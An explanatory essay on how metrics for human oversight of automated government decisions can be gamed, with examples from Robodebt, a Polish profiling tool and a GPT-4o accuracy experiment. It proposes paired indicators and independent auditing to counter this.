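When managers reward a number, people change their behaviour and the number becomes less informative. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Robodebt is an extreme example. According to EDPS, performance targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without properly reviewing them.

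Selecting which cases to count can distort better indicators too. Yorke raised the measured accuracy of one GPT-4o setup from 69.6% to 79.0% without changing any answers, by keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed. An agency could do the same by removing files from its audit whenever the experts disagree. Mistakes are often most likely in those files, though the agency might sincerely think they are a poor basis for judging staff.

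Rules that send only uncertain cases to an official can have a similar weakness. Yorke applied one confidence threshold to all eight setups, and the share of answers flagged for review ranged from 0.9% to 41%. Part of this gap may come from how the experiment extracted the confidence scores, but an update could still sharply reduce human review without any change to the written rule. The agency should therefore also report how many cases a person examined.

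Monitoring can also discourage the behaviour it is supposed to measure. When Poland's job centres introduced their profiling tool, a trainer warned staff not to correct its results "because the Ministry will check it", according to research that the Dutch authority cites. Clerks who expect to explain every override may stop overriding. The agency's log would then contain few overrides, and those might have a high success rate because staff attempted only the safest ones.

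Agencies can make gaming harder by publishing each indicator with a second figure that would expose it:

- the catch rate with the share of correct recommendations that officials rejected
- the audited error rate with the number of files left out and the reasons
- the share of overrides that were right with the number of overrides and changed inputs
- the time taken to correct errors with the number still open

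The people who measure results should not gain from good ones. EDPS describes a proposal by Laux to build distrust into oversight, including by giving auditors fixed terms or rotating them, and by publishing the results of tests of human oversight. Rotation makes auditors less likely to become too close to the office they check, but new auditors need time to learn its rules.

An agency can decide in advance how it will respond to a bad score. It might promise that if reviewers catch fewer than 40% of seeded errors, it will suspend one-click acceptance within a week and have experts re-decide 100 recent cases within a month. Managers would then be judged on whether they act on time, not on the score itself. They could still avoid having to act by making the seeded errors easier to catch, so someone outside the office should choose the test cases.
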